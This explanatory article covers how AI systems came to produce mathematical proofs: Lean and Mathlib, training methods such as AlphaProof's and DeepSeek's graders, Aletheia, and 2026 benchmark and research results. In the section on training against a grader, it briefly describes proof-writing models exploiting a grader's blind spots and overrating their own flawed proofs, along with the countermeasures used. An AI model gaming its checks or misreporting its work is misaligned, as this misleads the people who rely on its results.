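# How far AI can automate the production of mathematical proofs

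## What is a proof, and what would human-level proof production mean?

Automated theorem proving, the production of mathematical proofs by computer, dates from the 1950s, but until 2026 people found almost every proof that mathematicians cared about. On October 6 of that year OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* a large batch of results on open problems, which are precisely stated mathematical questions that nobody has answered. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the batch contained 722 papers in 372 groups, drawn from about 4,000 problems that the company had given to an unreleased model. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime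 numbers are spread out. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). These results show that AI can prove theorems at the level of research. It is still unclear whether this ability will keep rising past that of the best human experts, how much it helps to run many copies of a model at once, and whether some proofs will stay out of reach.

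### One complete proof

A proof is an argument that establishes a mathematical statement from accepted assumptions by valid steps. The usual first example is the proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, which are the whole numbers above 1 with no divisors except 1 and themselves. The textbook chapter *Number theory* dates the first known written version, in Euclid's *Elements*, to about 300 BC. The proof is short enough to give in full, following Conrad's version in *The Infinitude of the Primes*.

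The argument needs a lemma, a smaller result proved on the way to the main one. The lemma is that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor. The number 2 does, since it is prime and divides itself. Now take a larger whole number n, and suppose that every whole number from 2 up to n − 1 has a prime factor. If n is prime, it is its own prime factor. If n isn't prime, then n = a × b, where a and b are whole numbers bigger than 1 and smaller than n. By supposition, a has a prime factor, which also divides n because a does. Applying this step to 3, then 4, and so on covers every whole number above 1.

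Now take any finite list of primes p₁, p₂, …, pᵣ, multiply them all together and add 1:

N = p₁ × p₂ × … × pᵣ + 1

By the lemma, N has a prime factor p. This p can't be on the list, because dividing N by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1. So no finite list can contain every prime.

People often misread the argument as showing that N is prime. The first five values (2 + 1, 2 × 3 + 1, 2 × 3 × 5 + 1 and the next two) are all prime, which encourages the mistake, but the sixth is 30031, which is 59 × 509. Examples can mislead for much longer than that. Conrad repeats a story from the mathematician Richard Borcherds, who once got a letter from someone with overwhelming numerical evidence that the reciprocals of the primes, 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 and so on, add up to slightly more than 3. Over all the primes below 100 million, they add up to about 3.17. But the full sum is infinite, and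 it grows so slowly that no calculator would ever give convincing evidence that it is infinite. This is why mathematicians insist on proof even where a computer has checked millions of cases.

### The same kind of thing in Lean

Even the argument above skips steps, such as why a division can't both leave a remainder of 1 and come out exact. Mathematicians skip far more in journal proofs and rely on expert readers to fill the gaps. A formal proof includes every step, written in a computer language so exact that a program can check them all.

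Most AI-written formal proofs are now in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. Lean is not itself an AI, as Rothgang (2026), in *Introduction to Mathlib*, takes care to point out; people can write it by hand, and for years they did. Here is a small theorem, that the sum of two even numbers is even, with a proof:

```lean
import Mathlib

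theorem sum_of_two_evens
    (x y : ℤ) (hx : Even x) (hy : Even y) :
    Even (x + y) := by
  obtain ⟨r, hr⟩ := hx
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := hy
  exact ⟨r + s, by omega⟩
```

The statement, which runs from `theorem` to `:=`, adapts an example in a beginner's guide by the Berlin research institute ZIB (2024). It introduces two integers, x and y, and two assumptions, `hx` and `hy`, that each of them is even. The claim, that x + y is even, comes just before `:=`. The last three lines above replace the guide's `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. "Even" here means "equal to some integer plus itself". The first of the three lines extracts from `hx` an integer r with x = r + r, and the second does the same for y with an integer s. The third gives r + s as the integer whose double is x + y, and `omega` runs an automatic procedure for simple arithmetic, which proves that x + y equals (r + s)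 + (r + s). Lean reports an error if r + s is changed to r + r.

Procedures such as `omega` are called tactics, and some are large and complicated programs. A reader of the proof doesn't have to trust them, because each tactic produces a piece of proof in a minimal logical language, and the kernel then checks it. The kernel is a small program inside a proof assistant that only decides whether a formal proof is valid. A bug in a tactic therefore can't make a false theorem pass, as Lean's reference manual explains. According to the lecture notes *Introduction to Lean*, the code outside the kernel runs to tens of thousands of lines and contains bugs. The kernel is small enough for outsiders to write their own version and check the same proof again. The guide *What is the kernel?* says this takes more than an afternoon but is well within reach of an amateur. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*,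 recommends running several such checkers, since relying on any single program is risky.

What the computer checks, then, is that this proof establishes this statement. Whether it is the statement anyone wanted is another matter, and the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* is explicit that Lean cannot tell. If somebody had defined `Even` wrongly, the kernel would happily accept a valid proof of something useless. Nor does a mathematical idea have just one correct translation. Mathlib's version of Euclid's theorem is

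```lean
theorem exists_infinite_primes (n : ℕ) : ∃ p, n ≤ p ∧ Prime p
```

or in words, for every natural number n there is a prime p at least as large as n. Nothing in the formula mentions infinity or lists of primes, and a human reader has to see that it amounts to the same thing. ZIB's own Lean version keeps Euclid's finite list. Mathlib's choice makes for a shorter proof, because in place of the product of a list it can use n!, the product of all the numbers from 1 to n, and look for a prime factor of n! + 1.

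Mathlib is Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems. Human experts vet what goes into it, which makes it the main defence against bad definitions. Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started it in 2017. By August 2026, according to Rothgang's count, it held 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions from 770 contributors, and had 60 reviewers, 28 of whom could accept contributions. Anyone writing a Lean proof can cite any of it instead of starting from scratch. Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which is partly why certifying a proof of it could take a single day.

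Formalization is the translation of a statement or proof from ordinary mathematical prose into a language such as Lean, and it used to be very slow. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack equal balls, took about 20 work-years and about 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days. Line counts are a poor measure of difficulty, though, because AI-written code tends to be bloated. For example, Hales mentions a formalization of a 24-dimensional relative of the Kepler problem that shrank from about 500,000 lines to about 200,000 after somebody pruned it.

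### The systems that write the proofs

The programs behind these results are language models, which have learned from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next and write by making such predictions repeatedly. They write in tokens, each about the size of a short word or part of one, and people measure a model's output and much of its cost in tokens. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, trying an approach and dropping it if it fails, much as a mathematician does on scrap paper.

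An agent is a running copy of a model that works through a task in many steps and can use tools such as code. An agent with access to Lean can write a formal proof, run the checker, read the error messages and try again. One model can run as one agent or as thousands at the same time. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the October results came from a single agent answering a single prompt. OpenAI estimates that each result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, one of its paid products. Agents don't always return what people asked for. In a case Anthropic describes, its model Claude did not settle the Riemann hypothesis but produced another new result along the way. Claude then offered to write the result up as a paper and advised that a human number theorist check it.

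### Five meanings of "human level"

People who argue about whether AI has reached human level in mathematics often mean different things by "human level", which can refer to at least five thresholds.

1. Solving contest problems in contest time. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, the best-known contest for school students, contestants get four and a half hours for three problems, on each of two days. The problems are hard, but each has a fairly short solution that the organisers already possess, and the contestants know this.

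2. Proving a lemma that an expert would hand to a colleague. Here the statement is probably true and the expert may have a rough idea why, but the proof takes specialist knowledge and perhaps days of work. The closest thing to a test is First Proof, a set of ten problems from leading researchers' own fields. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) contrasts them with contest problems: they call for complete arguments in specialised areas, and it takes an expert to judge whether an answer is right. At least a couple had been open for years before the researchers who set them found solutions, so parts of the test are harder than this threshold requires.

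3. Settling an open problem unaided. Nobody can promise that a solution exists within reach, or even that the statement is true. "Unaided" means that people supply the problem and no mathematical help after that. A great deal depends on which problem. Some are open because the best people in a field have failed at them for decades, and others because nobody has spent a week on them. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* deals with this by keeping to problems on which the main result had seen no progress for at least ten years.

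4. Matching the best specialist in every field. This is about breadth, and a single field in which some person can prove things that the machine can't is enough to fail it. No human being passes it.

5. Producing in a year what the whole profession produces in a year. This depends on price and on the supply of computers as well as on skill. It also needs some way of weighing results, because a count of papers would reward a machine for proving a great many things that nobody wanted to know.

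A system could pass these thresholds out of order. One that is weak in geometry, and so fails threshold 4, might still pass threshold 5 because it is strong in other areas. An expert who hands over a lemma expects to get a proof back most of the time, so a few successes are weak evidence that a system has passed threshold 2. The standard is looser for open problems, since human mathematicians fail at most of the ones they try, and a machine that succeeded one time in twenty would still be remarkable. For every threshold, it matters how often the machine succeeds and what the consequences of its failures are, as well as whether it has ever succeeded.

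### What mathematicians do besides proving

All five thresholds are about proving statements that someone has already written down. Mathematicians also choose problems, formulate definitions and conjectures, and explain results to each other. The discussion below covers this other work only where it bears on proving.

The boundary is blurred, because finding a proof usually means inventing something, as Euclid did with his number N, and the invention can be worth more than the theorem. In 1737 Leonhard Euler gave a new proof that there are infinitely many primes. His argument, as Conrad gives it, is to multiply together the fractions 1/(1 − 1/p) for every prime p. If there were only finitely many primes, the product would be finite. But multiplied out it becomes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without limit. A count of statements settled would not include Euler's proof, since the theorem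 was already 2,000 years old. Yet the same reasoning shows that the reciprocals of the primes have an infinite sum, and it suggested a general method for showing that a set of primes is infinite. A century later Dirichlet used that method to prove, among other things, that infinitely many primes end in the digit 7. Conrad knows of no elementary proof of that result.

Proof production depends on someone choosing what to prove. Some good questions are easy to ask. In 1963 Albert Mullin used Euclid's argument to generate a list of primes, at each step multiplying the primes already listed, adding one, and appending the smallest prime factor of the result. He asked whether every prime eventually appears, and the question was still open half a century later. The supply of such questions may depend on how people react to AI. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles,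 warned in September 2026 that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it (quoted in Willison, 2026). He fears that mathematicians will stop sharing their promising ideas.

People still help choose definitions and statements even when AI writes all the code. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) lets a model formalize a paper with little supervision when the aim is only to check that a theorem is correct, but guides the definitions and statements when exploring the overall structure of a proof or a field. Taylor also thinks that formalizing a theorem by hand to Mathlib's standard gives perhaps the deepest understanding of it, because the writer has to work out the best way to state it.

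AI can now produce proofs that establish a theorem without explaining why it is true. An agent can cite a theorem from a Lean library even if nobody understands why it holds, so a lack of explanation need not slow automated proving, but it does limit what people can learn from the proofs. *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (Quanta Magazine, October 2026) singled out the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, because human experts had unpacked it, unlike other recent AI proofs. The proof of the full hypothesis was released as 17 million lines of Lean with no readable paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports Alpöge's explanation that the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

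## How does a language model learn to write proofs?

A language model learns to write proofs in two main stages. Its developers first train it to predict text, which teaches it the vocabulary of mathematics and how proofs usually go. Then they set it problems, check its attempts and adjust it to do more of what worked. Systems differ most in how they tell good attempts from bad ones.

### Pretraining

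A language model is a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, a program shows the model a stretch of text and has it assign a probability to every token that might come next. The program then slightly adjusts each parameter in the direction that would have made the actual next token more likely, and repeats the process with more text. Because nobody has to label the text, it can run to trillions of tokens.

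The training of AlphaProof, a theorem prover from Google DeepMind, is unusually well documented. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports that the program was pretrained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, which it went through about 50 times. A much smaller round of imitation followed, on about 300,000 examples from Mathlib, each pairing a half-finished Lean proof with the tactic a human wrote next. This round took about 10 TPU days (a TPU day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day), and the trial and error that followed took about 80,000.

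A language model doesn't learn to write proofs well just by imitating published ones, because they leave out the failed attempts that came before them. A model trained only to predict such text will write something that looks like a proof whether or not the steps are valid.

### Learning from attempts

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The model tries something, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned high rewards. In mathematics, this is easiest to apply to problems with a known numerical answer. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a program compares the answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. This is a checkable reward, meaning one that comes from an automatic test of whether an answer or proof is right.

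A reward of 1 means more on a hard problem than on an easy one, so the training program needs to know how well the model usually does. One popular solution is to have the model attempt the same problem several times and compare the attempts with each other. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, use a method of this kind, Group Relative Policy Optimization, for a model from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Each attempt gets a score called its advantage:

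advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model makes 8 attempts at a problem and 2 succeed. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The training program adjusts the parameters to make every token of the successful attempts more likely and every token of the failed ones less likely, in proportion to their advantages.

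This is a crude way to assign credit, because a clever lemma becomes a little less likely if the attempt containing it fails, and a pointless detour becomes a little more likely if the attempt succeeds. The method relies on these errors mostly averaging out over a very large number of attempts.

The same calculation for other numbers of successes gives:

| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
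|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all 8 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, however much computing the attempts used. The same is true if all 8 succeed. (The standard deviation is also zero in both cases, so programs add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing zero by zero.)

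So developers need a large supply of problems that the current model solves some of the time. If it succeeds on one attempt in four, about 90% of groups of 8 attempts will contain both successes and failures. If it succeeds on one attempt in a thousand, fewer than 1% will, and developers will have to run about 125 groups to get a useful one. The model also needs harder problems as it improves. An early Lean prover from OpenAI handled this with what the company called statement curriculum learning, in which the prover works up through statements of varying difficulty. For research mathematics, this means a model can't learn to prove the Riemann hypothesis just by attempting it over and over. It has to learn on problems it sometimes solves, and developers have to hope that the skill carries over.

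Rewarding correct final answers was enough to bring models close to perfect scores on some school contests within a year. But Shao and colleagues point out that a model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning, and that many theorems have no numerical answer to check. For example, a model asked whether there are infinitely many primes would earn full marks for answering "yes", even if its reasoning were nonsense. Models rewarded for final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and accepted proofs with obvious flaws. Training a model to write proofs therefore requires a way to check the argument itself.

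### AlphaProof and the formal route

Lean can check a proof without human judgment, provided the problem is written in Lean. When DeepMind built AlphaProof, people had written far too few problems in Lean to train on, but plenty in ordinary language. The team therefore trained a version of Gemini, Google's main language model, to translate problems into Lean.

Experts first translated about 2,500 problems into Lean by hand. The translation model then practised on problems that already had an expert translation, and a low-powered version of AlphaProof tried to prove that the model's version was equivalent to the expert's. Successful translations went back into the training data, which grew to about 70,000 examples. Over the project, the model produced about 80 million Lean translations of about 1 million problems.

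Many of the translations were wrong. In a test on 50 Olympiad problems, the final version translated 60% correctly on the first try. The errors did limited damage, because a wrong translation is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. Translation took about 100,000 TPU days, more than the main round of training on the translated problems.

AlphaProof builds a proof one tactic at a time. At each point, Lean's state consists of the available assumptions and the goals still to prove. Hubert and colleagues illustrate this with Euclid's theorem, where the starting goal is to find a prime at least as large as n. One tactic worth trying is `let p := minFac (n! + 1)`, which introduces p as the smallest factor of n! + 1 apart from 1. Lean runs the tactic and returns a new state, and AlphaProof continues from there.

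A network with 3 billion parameters reads each state and produces a list of promising tactics, along with an estimate of how many more steps the proof needs. A search program uses these to grow a tree of possible proofs. In each state it chooses the tactic with the highest value of

γ^(T − 1) + c × P × √N / (n + 1)

Here T is the estimated number of steps left and γ is a number below 1, so the first term favours tactics that seem to bring the proof closer to its end. P comes from the probability that the network initially gave the tactic. N counts all the tactics the search has tried from this state, n counts how often it has tried this one, and c sets the balance between the two terms. The second term is ten times as large for an untried tactic as for one that the search has tried nine times with the same P and N. The search therefore spends most of its time on promising lines but keeps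 returning to those it has tried less often.

Some tactics split a goal into several, all of which need proofs. The search then favours the goal that looks hardest and scores the whole position by its longest branch. This avoids work on the easy goals when another goal can't be proved.

During training, a program called the matchmaker chooses which statement to work on and decides at random whether AlphaProof should try to prove or disprove it. It favours statements that are new or that AlphaProof has solved on only some recent attempts over those that AlphaProof always or never solves, and it gives more search time to statements with recent failures. The network learns to imitate the tactics in the proofs and disproofs that AlphaProof finds, and the training program discards failed attempts. Unlike the group-relative rule, this method never pushes the model away from a bad attempt, but both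 need problems of middling difficulty.

AlphaProof can also continue training while it works on a single target problem, which helps when nothing in its ordinary training is close enough. Gemini first writes variants of the target, such as special cases, generalizations, possible lemmas and analogous problems. The most promising variants are used to generate more, for up to 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands. AlphaProof then trains on the variants and the target in the same way as before, which specializes it for that one problem. It occasionally proves one of the easier variants, so it has successes to learn from even when it can't yet prove the target.

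On a set of past Olympiad problems, AlphaProof solved 43.7% with 12 TPU hours of search per problem, and 58.3% with 500 TPU days of this extra training. The second result took a thousand times as much computing and was only about 15 percentage points higher, though the gain came from the hardest problems. At the 2024 Olympiad, experts first wrote the problem statements in Lean, and AlphaProof then took two or three days to find each of its three solutions. When a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini suggested hundreds of candidates and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

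AlphaProof's main limitation is that it can only work with concepts that someone has defined in Lean. Mathlib was so poorly suited to Olympiad geometry problems that DeepMind used a separate program for those problems. Hubert and colleagues expect research to be even harder, because mathematicians keep adding new concepts, whereas contest problems use a fixed set.

### Training against a grader

A model that writes its proofs in prose can use any concept it can describe, but the proofs then need a grader. DeepSeek trained a second model to grade them. The team collected 17,503 contest problems, had an existing model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound one with small errors or gaps scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scored 0. The team then used reinforcement learning to train the grader to list a proof's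 faults and predict its score. The grader's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the expert's score and s′ is the grader's.

With this reward, the grader can get full marks for giving a bad proof a low score even if the faults it lists don't exist. DeepSeek therefore trained another model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the faults exist and justify the score, and multiplied the grader's reward by the result. The average quality of the grader's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier itself measured that quality, so the improvement may be somewhat overstated.

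The grader's scores then served as rewards for the model that writes the proofs. Shao and colleagues found that a model which writes a proof and assesses it in one go tends to call it correct, even when a separate grader easily finds mistakes. They made honesty part of the reward:

reward = 0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (score of the self-assessment)

The self-assessment scores well if it matches the grader's verdict and describes real faults. A model that writes a worthless proof gets 0 if it rates the proof as perfect, and up to 0.24 if it rates the proof as a failure and explains what went wrong. A correct proof with an accurate assessment gets 1. The model therefore scores higher by admitting failure than by falsely claiming success, and it scores highest by solving the problem.

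A writer that trains for long enough against a fixed grader will tend to discover the grader's blind spots, for example by stating a false step so smoothly that the grader doesn't question it. DeepSeek's remedy was to keep retraining the grader on the writer's latest proofs. At first people labelled these proofs, with the grader's reports to help them. Later the process ran automatically:

1. The grader reviews each proof many times.
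2. Wherever a review reports a fault, the meta-verifier checks it several times and takes a majority vote.
3. If enough of the harshest reviews survive this vote, the proof gets their score. If no review finds a genuine fault, the proof gets a 1. The team discards anything in between or sends it to an expert.

The last two rounds of training used no human labels. The method depends on faults being easier to confirm than to find, which seems right for most mathematical errors. It offers less protection against an error that every copy of the grader overlooks, because repeated reviews by one model are not independent. DeepSeek reports that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but this was on contest problems, where proofs are short and the methods are familiar.

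The finished model combines writing and grading on hard problems. It starts with 64 proofs and reviews each one 64 times. It then takes the 64 best proofs, selects 8 reviews of each, preferably ones that found faults, and writes a separate revision of the proof for each selected review. It repeats this for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passes all 64 reviews. Using this procedure, the model completely solved 11 of the 12 problems on a 2024 undergraduate contest.

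### Aletheia and the limits of grading

In February, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's Aletheia, which applies a similar cycle to research problems. Its generator writes a solution and its verifier looks for flaws. If the flaws are small, a reviser repairs the solution and returns it to the verifier. If a flaw is critical, the generator starts again. All three run on Gemini Deep Think, a version of Gemini that reasons at length. The cycle ends when the verifier accepts a solution or, according to *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*, when the system reaches a preset number of calls to the model. If it reaches that limit, Aletheia can report that it has failed. Luong and Mirrokni (2026) say in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* that this ability to report failure made researchers'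 work more efficient.

The verifier misses many errors. DeepMind ran an early version of Aletheia on 700 open problems from the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and it returned 212 solutions. Mathematicians could give a clear verdict on 200 of these and found 137 wrong. Another 50 were correct only under an unintended reading of the problem, and the remaining 13 solved the problem as Erdős meant it.

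The more attempts a generator makes, the more likely a verifier is to accept a wrong proof. Suppose a verifier catches 95% of wrong proofs, and a generator produces 20 wrong proofs of a statement it cannot prove. If the verifier's mistakes are independent, there is about a 64% chance that it accepts at least one of them. On a list of mostly unsolvable problems, then, most of the solutions that even a good verifier accepts will be wrong. This means a verifier that works well for contests may be far too unreliable for open problems.

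Aletheia did much better on First Proof, the set of ten research problems. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of it and added a final check in which Deep Think reviewed each solution line by line. This check eliminated one solution and revised two others. Both versions left the same four problems unanswered. Experts judged nine of the 12 remaining solutions correct, though they disagreed about one of the nine. The final check had revised one of the other three but missed its fatal flaw. The proof used a rule about certain geometric shapes that holds only under a finiteness condition, and it never established that condition. Feng and colleagues credit the improvement since the Erdős run to better models and a better workflow. It must also have helped that every First Proof problem had a known solution, so there were fewer hopeless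 cases in which the generator could keep submitting wrong proofs until the verifier accepted one.

Another safeguard is to stop the verifier from seeing the prover's reasoning. *QED* (2026), which describes an open-source system for proving research-level statements, attributes circular reasoning to shared context, in which the verifier accepts a claim because it has already seen the prover's argument for it. The system therefore gives the prover and verifier separate contexts. It also requires the prover to mark the key original step of each proof, since models tend to explain the easy parts in detail and the hard part too briefly. In one test the verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts agreed with all 17 decisions. This is encouraging, but a verifier that was wrong about 16% of the proofs it accepted would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of making no mistakes in 17.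 The result also doesn't show how many of the 197 rejected proofs were correct.

### Prose first, Lean afterwards

Many systems in 2026 combine the two routes. They look for a proof in prose, which is quicker to write and can use results that aren't in Mathlib, and then translate it into Lean to check whether it is correct.

*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes one such design. An agent called Rethlas writes an informal proof. One part of it generates the proof using methods that the developers took from human mathematicians, such as trying small examples, and another part criticizes the proof until it finds no more problems. A second agent, Archon, then translates the proof into Lean and fills any gaps. Rethlas doesn't have to be right every time, because a mistake that its own verifier misses should show up when Archon can't complete the Lean version.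 Someone still has to check that the Lean statement is the intended one.

Tools help models write informal proofs. Deep Think can run code to test a conjecture on many cases before it tries to prove it. Aletheia can also search the web, which Luong and Mirrokni say prevents invented citations and calculation errors. They also recommend asking a model to either prove or refute a statement, so that it doesn't just argue for whatever the prompt suggests. AlphaProof's matchmaker serves a similar purpose when it picks at random whether to attempt a proof or a refutation.

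### What the laboratories have disclosed

DeepSeek released its model and described its training method, including the prompts. DeepMind described AlphaProof's method in similar detail and published Aletheia's prompts and outputs, but has revealed little about how it built Deep Think, which does all of Aletheia's reasoning. Developers have disclosed even less about the strongest systems of late 2026, so the public has to piece together their design from interviews and brief announcements.

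OpenAI's researchers have described its approach only in general terms. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), two members of the team behind OpenAI's 2025 Olympiad model said they had used reinforcement learning, found a way to grade work that has no single right answer, and extended the model's thinking time from minutes to hours. They didn't say what graded the work during training. The model used no outside tools during the contest, so it can't have relied on Lean there. In February 2026 OpenAI said it was training a new model to reason more rigorously and to think for many hours while remaining confident in its conclusions. An unfinished version solved two First Proof problems, and later versions from the same training run solved at least three more, by the company's estimate. Staff sometimes helped by suggesting strategies to retry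 and passing the model's work to ChatGPT for checking.

With the October release, OpenAI published ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing it used, and figures on how many problems it had attempted. It also published Lean versions of many of the proofs and promised to add others as it obtained them, which suggests that at least some of the formalization came after the prose proofs. It published nothing about how it had trained the model.

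The next day, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry's claims, objected that OpenAI had referred to a procedure without describing it (Marcus 2026, *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*). He added that outsiders knew nothing about the model's architecture, training or failure rate. It was also unclear whether the model had written each proof in one go for Lean to check, or had revised it using Lean's feedback. The complaint about the failure rate goes too far, given the figures on attempted problems, but his other complaints are fair. Most results came from one agent and one prompt, but a single agent could still have run Lean many times before it answered.

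Marcus thinks the model might be a real step towards general intelligence, or just a clever use of Lean and artificial training data that wouldn't work outside mathematics. The answer also matters within mathematics, because a model that learned mainly from Lean may be weaker in fields that Mathlib covers badly. If it learned mainly from a grader, what it can prove depends more on whether the grader can still detect mistakes in mathematics that no expert has seen before.

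## How fast did ability rise from school contests to open problems?

In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal level in a contest for school students. In May 2026, 22 months later, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that had stood for nearly 80 years. Several tests cover the period in between, but their questions, marking and computing limits differ.

### The Mathematical Olympiad

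The International Mathematical Olympiad has six problems worth seven points each, and graders mark the written proofs. About 8% of contestants win gold, according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025).

On the 2024 Olympiad problems, AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry scored 28 of the 42 points, IT-Online reports, but only with the expert translation and days of searching described above. A year later, general-purpose language models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, for 35 points and a gold-medal score. They worked in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit. The Olympiad's graders marked Google's solutions. OpenAI didn't officially enter, and GDN Online reports that three former medallists marked its answers.

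At the 2026 Olympiad in Shanghai, contestants needed 29 points for gold, and one member of the British team scored a perfect 42, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026). So 35 points is a very good score, but the best students can still beat it. By then the contest was no longer a useful measure of the strongest AI systems, which were being used on research problems.

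### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of original problems that the research institute Epoch AI obtained from professional mathematicians. Its hardest part, Tier 4, contains problems that can take experts weeks to solve, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

FrontierMath grades final answers, not proofs. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model can reason and run Python code for up to a million tokens, then submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number or a formula. It gets 1 point if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. This makes grading easy and objective, but a model can score by computing many cases, spotting a pattern and using it without proving that it holds.

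When GPT-5.2 Pro set a record on FrontierMath Tier 4 in January 2026, the mathematician Jay Pantone found that its answers to his two problems were valid but used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* also reports that Joel Hass, who works on low-dimensional geometry, responded to a correct answer by suggesting a harder version of his problem, and the model solved that too. Another mathematician, whose problem remained unsolved, thought models got it wrong because they made a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. He had tried to prove it in his own research and found that the truth was subtler.

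| Model | Tier 4 score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% (6 of 48) | original |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% (15 of 48) | original |
| GPT-5.5 | about 75% | corrected |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | corrected |

The scores for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, and the last score comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), published by the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reported that by September 22, 2026, Astra had also solved the one Tier 4 problem no model had solved before. In about a year, the test therefore went from mostly unsolved to no longer useful for comparing the best models.

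Fixes to the test may account for part of the rise after GPT-5.2 Pro. In June 2026 Epoch addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4 it corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven, so even a flawless solver might have lost marks on the old version. But the fixes can't explain most of the later gains, because GPT-5.5 and Astra scored 23 percentage points apart on the same corrected test.

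OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 problems on the original version, along with their solutions. Epoch keeps the other 20 private. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 and 10 of the 20, whereas a model that had learned the solutions should have done better on the 28.

### First Proof

First Proof is closer to ordinary research and requires proofs. Its organisers collect lemmas that mathematicians have proved in their own work but not yet published, so a model can't find the solutions online. For the first round, in February 2026, they posted ten problems and gave anyone a week to try them, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*.

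Public models produced proofs for all ten problems, and two were correct. OpenAI's internal model produced the five probable solutions mentioned above. The company initially counted a sixth, but the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis convinced it that the proof was wrong. For some problems, its staff picked the best of several attempts, and for some they asked the model to expand parts of a proof after hearing from experts. The total of five therefore reflects some human selection as well as the model's ability. The organisers did not grade any solutions in that round.

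First Proof had much stricter rules in June. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten new problems with known proofs of at most eight pages. The organisers ran every system themselves, with no human help and a limit of 24 hours. Thirty experts then reviewed the anonymous solutions much as they would journal papers, with at least two experts on each solution. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The problems were probably harder than a typical lemma, because the organisers had first tried them on several public models for up to 30 minutes each, and no model had solved any of them.

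OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro ran by itself, with a single prompt per problem. The other three entrants were harnesses, software that calls a model many times to split up a problem and check the work. The best harness, ProofCouncil, from a team based mainly in Zurich, passed on seven problems, compared with five for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Running all the problems cost $117 with ChatGPT and about $3,200 with ProofCouncil. The rules allowed only publicly available models, which, as Nature pointed out, excluded Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

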